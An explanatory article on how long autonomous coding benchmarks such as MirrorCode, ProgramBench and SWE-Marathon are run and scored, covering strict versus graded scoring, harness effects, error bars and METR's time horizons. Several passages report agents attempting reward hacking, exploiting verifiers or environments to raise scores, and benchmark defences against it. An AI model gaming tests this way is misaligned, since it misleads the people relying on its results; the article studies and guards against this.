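# Scoring long autonomous coding tasks: pass-or-fail rules, graded scores and the effect of the harness

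## How a multi-hour coding task is run and graded

An AI coding agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it open files, run commands, edit code and read the results. That software is called the *harness*, or the scaffold in many papers. It consists of the prompts, the tools, the loop that repeatedly calls the model, the memory handling and the rule for stopping. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. For years, most of those tasks were small repairs to existing code. In 2026, several groups published benchmarks with tasks that take an agent hours or days, such as rebuilding a whole program from its documentation. Scoring conventions developed for small repairs were less obviously suited to these longer tasks.

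### A single run

Gotree is a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of Go code. It is one of the 25 programs in *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI developed with the evaluation group METR. The agent has to write a working replacement for gotree without seeing its source code. One attempt by one agent at one task is a *run*, also called a trial, rollout or attempt in other sources.

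The run begins with an instruction and a container, an isolated computing environment with its own files and tools. In the setup that Epoch AI describes, the agent gets documentation, example test inputs and the original program in a form that it can execute but not read. To learn what gotree does with some odd input, the agent feeds it that input and looks at the output. There is no internet connection, so it can't look up the source. Starting the container, launching the agent and collecting the result is the job of an *evaluation framework*, such as Inspect or Harbor, and one framework can run many harnesses. (MirrorCode blurs the line a little, since Epoch AI built its harness from an agent that comes with Inspect.)

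The harness then sends the model the instruction and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, such as a shell command. The harness executes it in the container, appends the output to the history, and calls the model again, and the loop repeats. Xiaomi's *MiMo Code* describes an agent with the same division of labour, in which the model handles reasoning and decisions while the runtime around it manages tools, stores state and assembles the input for each round. The full log of messages, tool calls, outputs and edits is called the *trajectory*.

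The model keeps no memory between calls, so in the simplest design the harness sends the entire history every time, which greatly increases the cost. Suppose each round adds 2,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. After 100 rounds the history is 200,000 tokens long, but the model has read 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) tokens in total, or about 10 million. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that input dominated the cost of short bug-fixing tasks, even though providers charge much less for text they have recently processed. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied longer tasks in *SWE-Marathon*, a benchmark of 20 large engineering tasks. Across their runs they counted 36.3 billion input tokens and 193 million tokens written by the models, about half a percent of the total. Most of the 10 billion tokens that Epoch AI allows per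 attempt on its current leaderboard therefore go to rereading the history.

In a long run, the history eventually outgrows the model's context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at once. The window was at most about a million tokens for the models that Desai and colleagues ran, and at 2,000 tokens a round the history reaches a million after 500 rounds. The usual remedy is *compaction*, in which the harness replaces earlier parts of the run with a summary. Whatever the summary leaves out is lost unless the agent wrote it to a file. In the SWE-Marathon data, none of the 71 scored runs in which the harness Terminus 2 summarised its history passed, against 8.9% of its other runs. Compaction may not be the cause, because the runs that need it are the longest ones, and a run is often long because it is going badly.

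While it works, the agent can use a tool in MirrorCode to check its current code against the *visible tests* as often as it likes. Epoch AI keeps back the *hidden tests*, on average 34% of the total, for the final scoring, because an agent that could see every test could pass them all with a lookup table of expected outputs. Desai and colleagues argue that if every test is hidden, task writers may have to give over-specific instructions to make up for the feedback that an engineer would normally have. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark of rebuilding tasks, does hide every test, but there too the agent can query the original program, which gives it much the same feedback as a visible test.

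The run ends when the agent submits or runs out of time or tokens. Its final state is then scored by the *verifier*, which is the set of tests, scripts or judges used for grading. For MirrorCode, the scoring process copies the agent's code to a separate container without the original program, runs it on both visible and hidden tests, and checks that the output is identical to gotree's. The separation is meant to prevent *reward hacking*, which means seeking a high score by exploiting the verifier or the environment instead of doing the task. For example, a thin wrapper around the original gotree would fail because the container has no gotree for it to call. Desai and colleagues found at least one exploit-like action in 13.8% of their runs, though no run in which they found a finished exploit earned a positive score. Their audit could catch only exploits that left traces.

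The last step is to convert the test results into a score. Suppose *k* of *n* checks pass. A *strict score* is 1 if *k* = *n* and 0 otherwise. A *graded score* gives credit for partial success, in the simplest case *k*/*n*. One can also set a *threshold*, such as 0.95, and count a run as a pass if its graded score reaches it. Some verifiers add a *blocking criterion*, a requirement whose failure sets the whole score to zero. ProgramBench treats cheating this way, counting a run as resolved only if it passes every test and has not been flagged for cheating. Harbor, which defines a task as an instruction, an environment and a test script, allows any of these scoring rules because it requires only that the script write out a numerical reward, which may be a fraction.

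The choice of scoring rule matters a great deal for gotree. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only an edge case in a niche command for manipulating date annotations. Their graded score is 0.9995, which clears any usual threshold, but their strict score is 0. This is a *near miss*, a run that fails the strict rule but passes almost all checks. Epoch AI reports in its main text that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved gotree in 14 hours for $251, work that Epoch AI thinks would take an unaided engineer 2 to 17 weeks. In a footnote, it acknowledges that the task is not solved under the benchmark's 100% rule.

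### From bug fixes to whole programs

Strict scoring came to these tasks from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), where it fitted well. The benchmark contains 2,294 cases from GitHub in which a programmer fixed a reported issue and contributed tests with the fix. For each case, it has two lists of tests: those that failed before the human fix and passed after it, and those that passed both times. A model's patch resolves the issue if every test on both lists passes. A missing test counts as a failure, and a patch that cannot be applied scores zero. The main result is the share of issues resolved, which is called the *pass rate* (also pass@1, solve rate or resolved rate) when the model gets a single attempt per task. The 2023 experiments did not use agents. A retrieval system picked some files, the model answered with a patch, and the best model resolved 1.96% of the issues.

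Partial credit adds little for repairs this small. About 60% of the SWE-bench tasks have only one test that the fix must turn from failing to passing, so no partial score is possible on that measure. Counting the other tests would inflate scores. A median of 51 further tests check existing behaviour, and the untouched code already passes them. On a task with one target test and 51 of these, an agent that did nothing would score 51/52, or 98%. The all-or-nothing rule avoids this problem. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, survey later coding benchmarks and find that they vary the domain, the length and the kind of verifier but still report a single end-to-end pass rate.

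On ProgramBench, by contrast, the agent has to rebuild a program starting with no code. Yang and colleagues discard any test that a dummy program can pass, so the fraction of tests passed starts from about zero. Benchmarks also differ in the size of their tasks. The table compares SWE-bench with three long benchmarks and a recent short one, CropChat, which Lu, Zeng and colleagues reconstructed from real conversations between developers and agents (*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, 2026).

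| Benchmark | Source | Size of the job | Tests per task | Limit on a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Jimenez and colleagues | 33 changed lines (mean) | 121 (mean), 9 of them for the fix itself | no action loop in 2023 |
| CropChat | Lu and colleagues | 411 changed lines (median) | 11 (median) | 45 minutes |
| ProgramBench | Yang and colleagues | 8,635 lines (median) | 770 (median) | 6 hours, 1,000 steps |
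| SWE-Marathon | Desai and colleagues | 40 to 400 expert hours | about a dozen to 68,186 | 2 to 10 hours |
| MirrorCode leaderboard | Epoch AI | about 16,000 lines for gotree | hundreds to thousands | 7 days, 10 billion tokens |

Long coding tasks do not always have more tests than short ones. SWE-bench tasks have plenty of tests, but few of them cover the new behaviour, and some of the longest tasks have only a few demanding checks. In SWE-Marathon, the task of building a payments service has 12 tests, while the task of building a Java language server has 68,186.

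The two groups differ clearly in run length. On CropChat the median run took between 4 and 20 minutes, depending on the agent. The longest MirrorCode run that Epoch AI mentions went on for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600 (the leaderboard's present seven-day limit would have cut it off). The groups differ less sharply in token use. The median SWE-Marathon run used 7.6 million tokens, not far above the 5 to 6 million that one model averaged on CropChat. But the SWE-Marathon mean is 27.2 million and the largest run reached 877 million, so the difference comes from the largest runs. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of 46 long command-line tasks, reports an average of 9.8 million tokens and 88.9 minutes per run. The limit was 90 minutes, which suggests that many runs ended because time ran out, not because the agent chose to stop. The three strongest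 models stopped sooner, after 71 to 75 minutes on average.

Long runs like these reopened the question of scoring. Under pass-or-fail scoring, an agent that completes most of a workflow and fails at the last step gets the same zero as one that never got started. Of the 782 runs Li and colleagues report, 50 reached a graded score of 0.95 and 241 stayed below 0.05. The other 491, nearly two thirds, made some progress that pass-or-fail scoring would count as zero. Yang and colleagues are warier of partial credit. They report the share of tests passed on ProgramBench but consider it meaningful only for comparing models with each other, since one failed test can point to a fundamental flaw and the share of tests passed does not reliably track the share of functionality that works. Both positions seem partly right, and which one applies depends on the tests.

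### Six choices behind one number

Lu and colleagues report that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, solved 39.3% of CropChat's tasks. The tasks are short, but the study varied many other factors, so the figure is a convenient example of what goes into a score. It depends on six choices: the tasks, the verifier, the scoring rule, the harness, the limits and the way of averaging runs.

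Scores vary with the tasks, even when the model, harness and scoring rule stay the same. Another model in the study, GPT-5.6 Terra, passed 26.4% on CropChat and 20.8% on tasks from one company's private code. The verifier can have a larger effect. Lu and colleagues had a language model write the tests, then corrected those that wrongly rejected good solutions or accepted bad ones. On 87 Terra runs, the corrected tests raised the pass rate from 21.8% to 48.3% without any change to the agent's code. This is close to a worst case, since the runs came from 30 tasks chosen because the correction had changed their tests. The scoring rule also matters. CropChat requires a solution to pass every test and a code quality check. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, the leading model, Grok 4.5, passed 28.3% of tasks when the threshold was 0.95 and 19.6% when a perfect score was required.

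Kimi K3's 39.3% was also measured with a particular harness, OpenAI's Codex. With another, called Pi, it scored 30.9%. GPT-5.5's score stayed within about one point across all three harnesses in the study, so there is no standard correction for the harness. The time limit can explain only part of Kimi K3's drop. A run that reaches 45 minutes counts as a failure, which happened in 6.1% of Kimi K3's runs with Codex and 12.7% with Pi. But among the runs that finished in time, the share passing all tests was also 7.6 points lower with Pi.

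The final step is to average the results. Lu and colleagues ran each task three times, and 39.3% is the pass rate over all those runs. The same agent scores 57.3% if a task counts as solved when any of the three runs passes, and 23.8% if all three must pass. All three figures are legitimate summaries of the same runs. They differ so much because agents are inconsistent. Across the study, 22.8% of task-agent pairs passed on some runs and failed on others. Costs also vary between runs. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs on the same problem typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest.

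Gorinova and colleagues, who work at the company Tessl and build their own harnesses, conclude that anyone who compares two leaderboard entries is comparing two systems, not two models. This is a fair caution, but how much the two comparisons differ has to be measured. The one-point spread for GPT-5.5 and the eight-point spread for Kimi K3 suggest that the difference varies by model. Interpreting a score on a long coding task therefore requires knowing what a strict or graded score can show about a model, and how much of the score is due to the model.

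## The arithmetic of all-or-nothing scoring

An agent can pass almost every check on a task and still have little chance of a perfect run. If it passes each of *n* independent checks with probability *p*, its chance of passing all of them is *p*ⁿ. On a task with 2,000 checks, about as many as gotree has, an agent that passes each check 99.9% of the time has a 13.5% chance of a perfect run. At 99.95% per check, the chance is 36.8%.

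These results depend on the expected number of failures per run, *n*(1 − *p*), because *p*ⁿ is very close to e^(−*n*(1 − *p*)) when *p* is near 1. At 99.9% the agent fails two checks per run on average, so about e⁻², or 13.5%, of its runs are perfect. At 99.95% it fails one, and about e⁻¹, or 36.8%, are perfect. The number of checks therefore matters as much as the pass rate. At 99.9% per independent check, an agent would have a perfect run 98.8% of the time on the SWE-Marathon task with 12 tests and practically never on the one with 68,186.

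### Checks that fail together

Software checks are rarely independent. If a rebuilt gotree misreads one file format, every check that uses that format fails. Suppose the 2,000 checks fall into 50 features of 40 checks each, and each feature passes or fails as a whole. An agent with a 99.9% chance on each feature gets a perfect run 95.1% of the time (0.999⁵⁰). If any fault breaks the whole program, the chance of a perfect run is 99.9%. The average share of checks passed is 99.9% in both cases, the same as for the agent with the 13.5% pass rate.

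The pass rate can also be lower than 13.5%. The formula assumes that all checks are equally hard. If some are harder than others, the product is lower for the same average. An agent that always fails gotree's date-annotation edge case but passes every other test passes 99.95% of tests on average and never passes the task. If an agent passes an average share *m* of *n* checks, its strict pass rate is at most *m* and at least the higher of zero and 1 − *n*(1 − *m*). For *m* = 99.9% and 2,000 checks, that rate could be anywhere from 0 to 99.9%, so converting one score into the other requires the results of individual runs.

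### Where each rule separates two models

The table applies both rules to agents of different quality. In the "independent" columns, each of the 2,000 checks passes or fails independently of the others. In the "features" columns, the same checks form 50 features of 40 checks each, and all the checks in a feature pass or fail together. The 0.95 threshold allows up to 100 failed checks, or two failed features.

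| Average share of checks passed | Strict, independent | Strict, features | Threshold 0.95, independent | Threshold 0.95, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 0% | 5% | 3% | 42% |
| 96% | 0% | 13% | 99% | 68% |
| 99% | 0% | 61% | 100% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 13.5% | 95.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 99.95% | 36.8% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |

If the checks are independent, the strict rule turns the 0.05-point gap between the last two agents into 23 points. It also gives zero to both the 94% agent and the 99% agent, though the weaker one fails six times as many checks. With 2,000 independent checks, strict scoring magnifies small differences between agents that pass more than about 99.6% of the checks and shrinks them below that rate.

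Strict scores also bunch together near 100%. On a task with about 2,000 independent checks, agents that pass 99.999% and 99.9995% of checks would have pass rates of 98% and 99%, although the second makes half as many errors. Their graded scores would be even closer together, so telling them apart requires harder tasks, not partial credit.

A threshold below 1 moves the steep part of the curve. With independent checks, going from 94% to 96% raises the pass rate from 3% to 99%, and the 23-point gap further up disappears. When whole features fail together, the pass rate rises only from 42% to 68%. A threshold is therefore most useful when the models being compared score close to it, which is a reason to report more than one, as Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench does.

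### Sharp metrics and sudden abilities

Researchers argued about this arithmetic before long coding benchmarks existed. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described abilities that small language models lack and larger ones have. On a typical graph, performance stays at chance level over a range of model sizes and then climbs steeply.

In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the jumps come from the choice of metric. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) summarises the argument with a score of the form *x*ⁿ, which appears to jump when only a few points on its curve are plotted. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If accuracy per token rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90% over three model sizes, the share of fully correct answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. Longer answers give a sharper curve, a pattern Schaeffer and colleagues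 reported in OpenAI's GPT-3 models, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025).

The explanation doesn't cover every case. Wei and colleagues had already considered it and rescored three text-generation tasks with metrics that give partial credit. The jump appeared under every one of these metrics. For some other tasks, such as unscrambling a word, they thought an exact match was the only sensible metric. The 2025 survey disputes that the claimed abilities "evaporate" under a different metric, and lists tasks, such as modular arithmetic, where it considers the smooth-progress account unconvincing.

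Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, object that a smooth metric may measure the wrong thing. One example they give is the Brier score, which penalises the squared error of a model's stated probabilities. They imagine two models that ignore the question. With four options, a model that always puts 100% on the same option has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% gets a much better score of 0.75. Du and colleagues also plotted performance against a model's training loss (its average prediction error) instead of its size, and found a tipping point that remained under continuous metrics. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, still describes the suddenness as contested.

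Both sides make a valid point that also applies to coding. A jump in a strict score is weak evidence of a sudden change in ability, because the formula produces such jumps even when progress is steady. But a smoothly rising graded score is informative only if it gives partial credit for something that matters. The do-nothing patch that passes 51 of 52 tests has the same defect as Du and colleagues' second model.

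### Error bars for repeated runs

Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks five times each and passes 26 of the 100 runs. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the pass rate is √(0.26 × 0.74 / 100), or 4.4 percentage points. If each task's five runs instead all passed or all failed (as nearly as a 26% pass rate allows), the repeats would add no information and the effective sample size would be 20. The standard error would then be √(0.26 × 0.74 / 20), or 9.8 points, and the 95% interval, about two standard errors on either side, would widen from 17–35% to 7–45%.

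Real agents fall between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between two runs on the same task and there are *k* runs per task, we multiply the first standard error by √(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the general method, called clustered standard errors. Many researchers don't use this or any similar method. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. In the example above, a standard error of 4.4 is 55% too small if 9.8 is correct.

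There is good evidence that the correlation is high. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's public data on 26 models and 228 tasks, where each model attempts each task several times. In 83% of these sets of runs, the runs all passed or all failed. The expected figure would be about 60% if runs were independent and success rates depended only on the model and the length of the task. Kimi K3's three CropChat scores (per run, in any of three runs and in all three) imply a correlation of about 0.53, which makes the standard error in the 20-task example 7.8 points. Running each task a thousand times would lower it only to about 7.1, while doubling the number of tasks would lower it to 5.5.

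These calculations treat the 20 tasks as a sample from a larger population of similar tasks. Someone who only wants to know how the agent would do on the same 20 tasks again can ignore the variation between tasks. If the agent's result on each task never changes, the standard error is then zero, not 9.8 points. Anyone who reports an error bar for a benchmark should therefore specify whether it applies to similar tasks in general or only to repeat attempts at the same ones. Claims about general coding ability need the wider error bar, which includes the variation between tasks.

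### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Two models' scores can differ clearly even when both have wide error bars. If the models attempt the same tasks, one can make a *paired comparison* by subtracting their scores on each task and calculating the standard error of the mean difference. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) restates Miller's formula, which divides the variance of the differences by the number of tasks and takes the square root.

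Suppose model A passes 40 of 100 tasks and model B passes 30, with one run per task. If the two sets of results are treated as separate samples, the ten-point gap has a standard error of 6.7 points, so it could easily be chance. But if B's 30 tasks are all among A's 40, the models differ on only ten tasks, all of which A passes. Comparing the results task by task then reduces the standard error to 3 points, less than a third of the gap.

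How much pairing helps depends on how much the models tend to do badly on the same tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found an average correlation of about 0.73 between different models' success across tasks. For two models with equally variable scores, pairing at that correlation cuts the standard error of the gap between them by almost half, as much as running nearly four times as many tasks would. The correlation is probably lower on most benchmarks of long tasks, because the tasks in Kwa and colleagues' study ranged from one second to 30 hours of human work, and any two models will do better on the one-second tasks.

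A leaderboard of ten models has 45 pairs to compare, and at the usual 5% significance level about two of those comparisons would look significant even if all the models were equal. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, runs every pairwise comparison and adjusts the results for the number of comparisons.

### When a graded score needs fewer runs

The scoring rule also affects how many runs a comparison needs. A standard rule of thumb is that each agent needs about 8 × (sum of the two variances) / gap² independent runs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, where the gap is the difference between the two average scores. Suppose two agents have average graded scores of 0.50 and 0.60, both with a standard deviation of 0.2, and strict pass rates of 2% and 6%. The graded comparison needs about 64 runs per agent and the strict one about 380.

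Graded scoring can need fewer runs to distinguish two agents, even when strict scoring shows a larger gap between them. For the agents that pass 99.9% and 99.95% of 2,000 independent checks, the strict gap is 23 percentage points, but strict results vary widely from run to run. The graded gap is only 0.05 points, but graded scores vary very little. By the same rule, the strict comparison needs about 52 runs and the graded one about 24.

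A graded score saves runs when partial credit varies more between models than between runs of the same model, but this isn't always the case. If one agent passes half its runs and abandons the other half at 0.8, while another always stops at 0.9, both average 0.9. No number of runs would separate them on that average, but a pass-or-fail score would do so almost immediately. Partial scores can also add noise if they depend on where an agent happened to run out of time.

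### Success in any of *k* attempts, or in all of them

Repeated runs allow two further measures. The *any-of-k* rate, usually written pass@k, is the share of tasks that an agent passes at least once in *k* attempts. The *all-of-k* rate, sometimes written pass^k, is the share that it passes every time, so it applies the strict rule to runs instead of checks. For a single task with success probability *p*, the any-of-k rate is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and the all-of-k rate is *p*ᵏ.

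These formulas apply to each task separately, and the results are then averaged. Putting in the overall pass rate instead gives the wrong answer. If Kimi K3 had a 39.3% chance on every CropChat task, it would pass 78% of them at least once in three attempts and 6% all three times. The actual figures, 57.3% and 23.8%, are much closer together because some tasks are easy for it and others are nearly impossible.

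METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a similar split for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. On tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds on the mixed tasks half the time, its pass rate is 50%, its all-of-5 rate is 34% and its any-of-5 rate is 66%, and more attempts would never let it solve more than two thirds of the tasks. If it had a 50% chance on every task, the all-of-5 rate would be 3% and the any-of-5 rate would be 97%.

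If an agent has made more than *k* runs, there is no need to estimate *p* first. With *c* passes in *N* runs, the all-of-k rate for the task is the share of possible groups of *k* runs that contain only passes, and the any-of-k rate is the share that contain at least one pass. For two passes in five runs and *k* = 3, nine of the ten possible groups contain a pass, so the any-of-3 rate is 90%.

Any-of-k suits a user who can easily check the results and keep a good one. All-of-k is a better guide when the agent works unattended and nobody would notice a bad result until later. Neither replaces the single-attempt rate, and comparing one model's any-of-5 score with another's single-attempt rate is unfair.

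### METR's time horizon

The measures so far treat a benchmark's tasks as interchangeable, but METR relates success to the length of a task, measured by how long a human expert needs to complete it. An agent's *time horizon* is the task length at which it has a given chance of success, not how long it can work. Kwa and colleagues timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. They used estimates for tasks without usable timings.

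Kwa and colleagues convert graded scores into passes and failures before any fitting. For HCAST, a collection of software tasks, the threshold is the target score given to the human participants. For RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. A pass on these tasks therefore means matching a person, which can be well short of a perfect score.

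They then fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 to 0 as tasks get longer. For a task of human length *t*, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* and β are fitted separately for each agent. When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. For an 80% chance, (*t*/*h*)^β has to equal 1/4, which puts the 80% horizon at *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). A small β means a gentle slope and a wide gap between the two horizons. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but both had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The choice of success rate changed the level of the trend and hardly affected its speed.

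The gap between the horizons also tests the independence assumption. If an agent failed at a constant rate per minute of human work, success would follow *p*ⁿ with minutes in place of checks, and the 80% horizon would be about a third as long as the 50% horizon. The actual gap is wider, so success falls more slowly with length than independent failures would predict. Results from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 computer-use tasks, are consistent with this. GPT-5.5 fully completed 24.0% of the tasks that would take people less than 45 minutes. At a constant failure rate, it would complete at most 6% of tasks of 90 to 137 minutes, but it completed 16.7%. However, that is only four of 24 tasks, and GPT-5.5 completed none of the longest tasks, which would take people 163 minutes or more.

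Strictly better results can lower a model's 50% horizon, as METR (2026) showed in a note on its modelling assumptions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Changing the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes cut that to 9 hours, but almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there force a gentler slope, which lengthens the 50% horizon.

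Nguyen and Fithian question a different assumption in the model, that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They estimated the shape of this relationship from the data and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their more flexible models predicted held-out results better than a straight-line version.

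For the strongest models, the bigger problem is a shortage of long tasks. METR calculates its intervals by resampling task families, then tasks, then runs, which accounts for the clustering of runs. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She adds that the long tasks are few and more often have guessed completion times. The suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the individual horizons, because all models attempt the same tasks and an unusually easy set raises every estimate together. ErnestScribbler (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the human timings in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%, while the doubling time changed by less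 than 10% in every variation.

METR has warned on its time horizons page since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November, and the full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. The longer tasks should raise the limit on reliable measurement, but the times people would need for them are estimates. The open-ended tasks, such as designing a new AI evaluation, have no automatic test of success, so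 METR's staff had to judge the results.

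## Rebuilding whole programs: the same runs under strict and partial scoring

A rebuilding task needs no human judge, because the original program's output is the right answer for every input. A single run can go through thousands of automatic checks, and anyone with the results can apply a strict or a graded scoring rule. MirrorCode and ProgramBench both work this way, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks on MirrorCode and none on ProgramBench.

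### MirrorCode's 100% rule

Epoch AI announced the MirrorCode benchmark in *The Epoch Brief* on 26 June 2026. Its 25 programs are grouped as small, medium or large and range from Unix utilities to cryptography tools and interpreters. Each task specifies which of six languages the agent must use to write its version. The tests come from the original programs' test suites, real-world data and cases written with the help of a language model. Epoch AI's 100% rule is strict in practice, because the output must match the original's exactly, including error messages, so even a reworded warning counts as a failure.

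The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives the paper's solve rates as 56% for Opus 4.7, 44% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 32% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. If every program counts equally, Opus 4.7's 12-point lead over GPT-5.5 equals three programs out of 25. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, a newsletter on AI research, called the findings striking but noted that the models still could not solve the hardest tasks.

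The original programs are open source, so the models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs that models had memorised them. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, which suggests that memorisation isn't the main source of the scores, though it may have helped. Cheating looks less likely to have raised the scores, because when Epoch AI told agents to get a high score by any trick, none succeeded with the current harness.

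The public leaderboard uses different settings from the paper. It leaves out the small programs and runs the other 15 in two languages each, usually Go and the much less common Ada. The paper limited small and medium programs to 1 billion tokens, compared with 10 billion on the leaderboard, and set no time limit. Leaving out the small programs should lower scores, while the larger token budget should raise them on medium programs. Epoch AI warns against comparing the two sets of results directly.

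A leaderboard score is based on 90 runs, three per task, but they cover only 15 programs. If a model solved half the programs every time and never solved the others, the standard error would be about 13 percentage points. Epoch AI averages the solve rate across programs, which at least avoids treating Go and Ada versions of one program as unrelated tasks.

### gotree under three rules

A 0.95 threshold allows up to 100 failed tests, so it could also pass versions of gotree worse than the near miss. The program has more than 40 commands. If its tests were spread evenly among them, each command would have about 50, and a version with two commands missing would still pass.

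| Version of gotree | Tests passed | Strict score | Passes at 0.95? | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rebuilt versions | 2,000 | 0 | yes | 0.9995 |
| Two commands missing (invented) | 1,901 | 0 | yes | 0.95 |
| Crashes on starting (invented) | 0 | 0 | no | 0 |

The strict rule gives all three versions the same score, and the threshold doesn't separate the best version from one missing two commands. The graded score does separate them, but 0.95 understates the problem for someone who needed one of the missing commands.

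Epoch AI calls the best versions near-perfect because, apart from that one edge case, they cover "essentially all scoped functionality". Unlike the three rules, this judgement depends on which test failed. It seems right here, because a fault in something central, such as reading input files, would have made far more than one test fail. Epoch AI keeps the 100% rule for the official solve rate and uses its own judgement only to describe the case. That is better than excusing failures in the official score after seeing them, which would give the people who run a benchmark a lot of discretion over its results.

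Epoch AI's footnote mentions more than one best-scoring implementation, so several runs probably failed the same test. If so, the failure isn't bad luck, and more attempts by the same models wouldn't help much. Since no implementation passed all 2,001 tests, gotree added nothing to any model's strict solve rate. Only partial scores can distinguish a model that passed nearly all the tests here from one that passed few or none.

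### ProgramBench: 200 programs, none fully rebuilt

Yang and colleagues at Meta, Stanford and Harvard published ProgramBench in May 2026. It has 200 programs, including the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg, and 248,853 tests. None of the nine models in the original study completely rebuilt any program. Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests on six programs (3.0%). Opus 4.6 reached that threshold on 2.5% of programs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1.6%, and the other six models on none.

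Each model attempted each program once, for 1,800 runs in total. About 0.8% of the runs passed at least 95% of the tests, and 207 (11.5%) passed at least 75%. Even at the 95% threshold, most models still had no successful runs, but the average share of tests passed differed a good deal between models.

Yang and colleagues argue for keeping the strict rule as the main measure because one failed test can point to a fundamental flaw. This is clearly possible, but how likely it is depends on how much of the program the flaw affects. If a flaw affects 1% of the behaviour that the tests sample, the chance that it causes at most one failure in a suite of 770 independent tests, the median size for ProgramBench, is about 0.4%. So a lone failure usually comes from something narrow, like gotree's date annotations.

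A narrow fault can still be serious. A rebuilt database that loses records only when the disk is full is unfit for use, but perhaps one test in thousands will reveal the fault. The tests also cover some programs thinly. In a comparison with the developers' own test suites, the ProgramBench tests for FFmpeg executed only 46.7% of its lines of code. With coverage that thin, one test may be the only check on a large area of the program, so its failure can matter more than its 1/*n* share of the score suggests.

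The argument therefore supports checking which test failed more than it supports giving every imperfect run a zero, since the strict rule doesn't identify the serious faults either. In the original results, the choice between a strict rule and a 0.95 threshold made little difference. More than 99% of runs failed over 5% of their tests, so the 0% result didn't come from applying a harsh rule to nearly finished programs.

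Passing every test would not prove that a rebuilt program is correct. Yang and colleagues point out that it could still behave differently from the original on untested inputs, or run far more slowly.

### Better tests and newer models

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* is a set of 50 tasks with the same design but more checks on test quality. Vetto audited the original benchmark and concluded that such tasks need protection against duplicated tests, faulty environments, exploitable scoring and unfair requirements. Five AI models explore each program in up to 15 separate attempts to write its tests. Vetto then removes duplicate tests. AI judges look for remaining problems, other agents repair them, and human reviewers make the final decisions.

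Duplicate tests and wrong tests affect strict and graded scores differently. If 100 tests in a suite of 770 check the same behaviour, that behaviour makes up 13% of the graded score. The duplicates don't change the strict score, because an agent that passes one of them passes them all. A single wrong test in that suite lowers a correct program's graded score by only 0.13 percentage points, but it makes a strict pass impossible. Removing duplicates therefore mostly makes graded scores more accurate, while correcting wrong tests mostly helps strict ones. Vetto reports the share of tasks with every test passed, an "almost" measure and the mean graded score.

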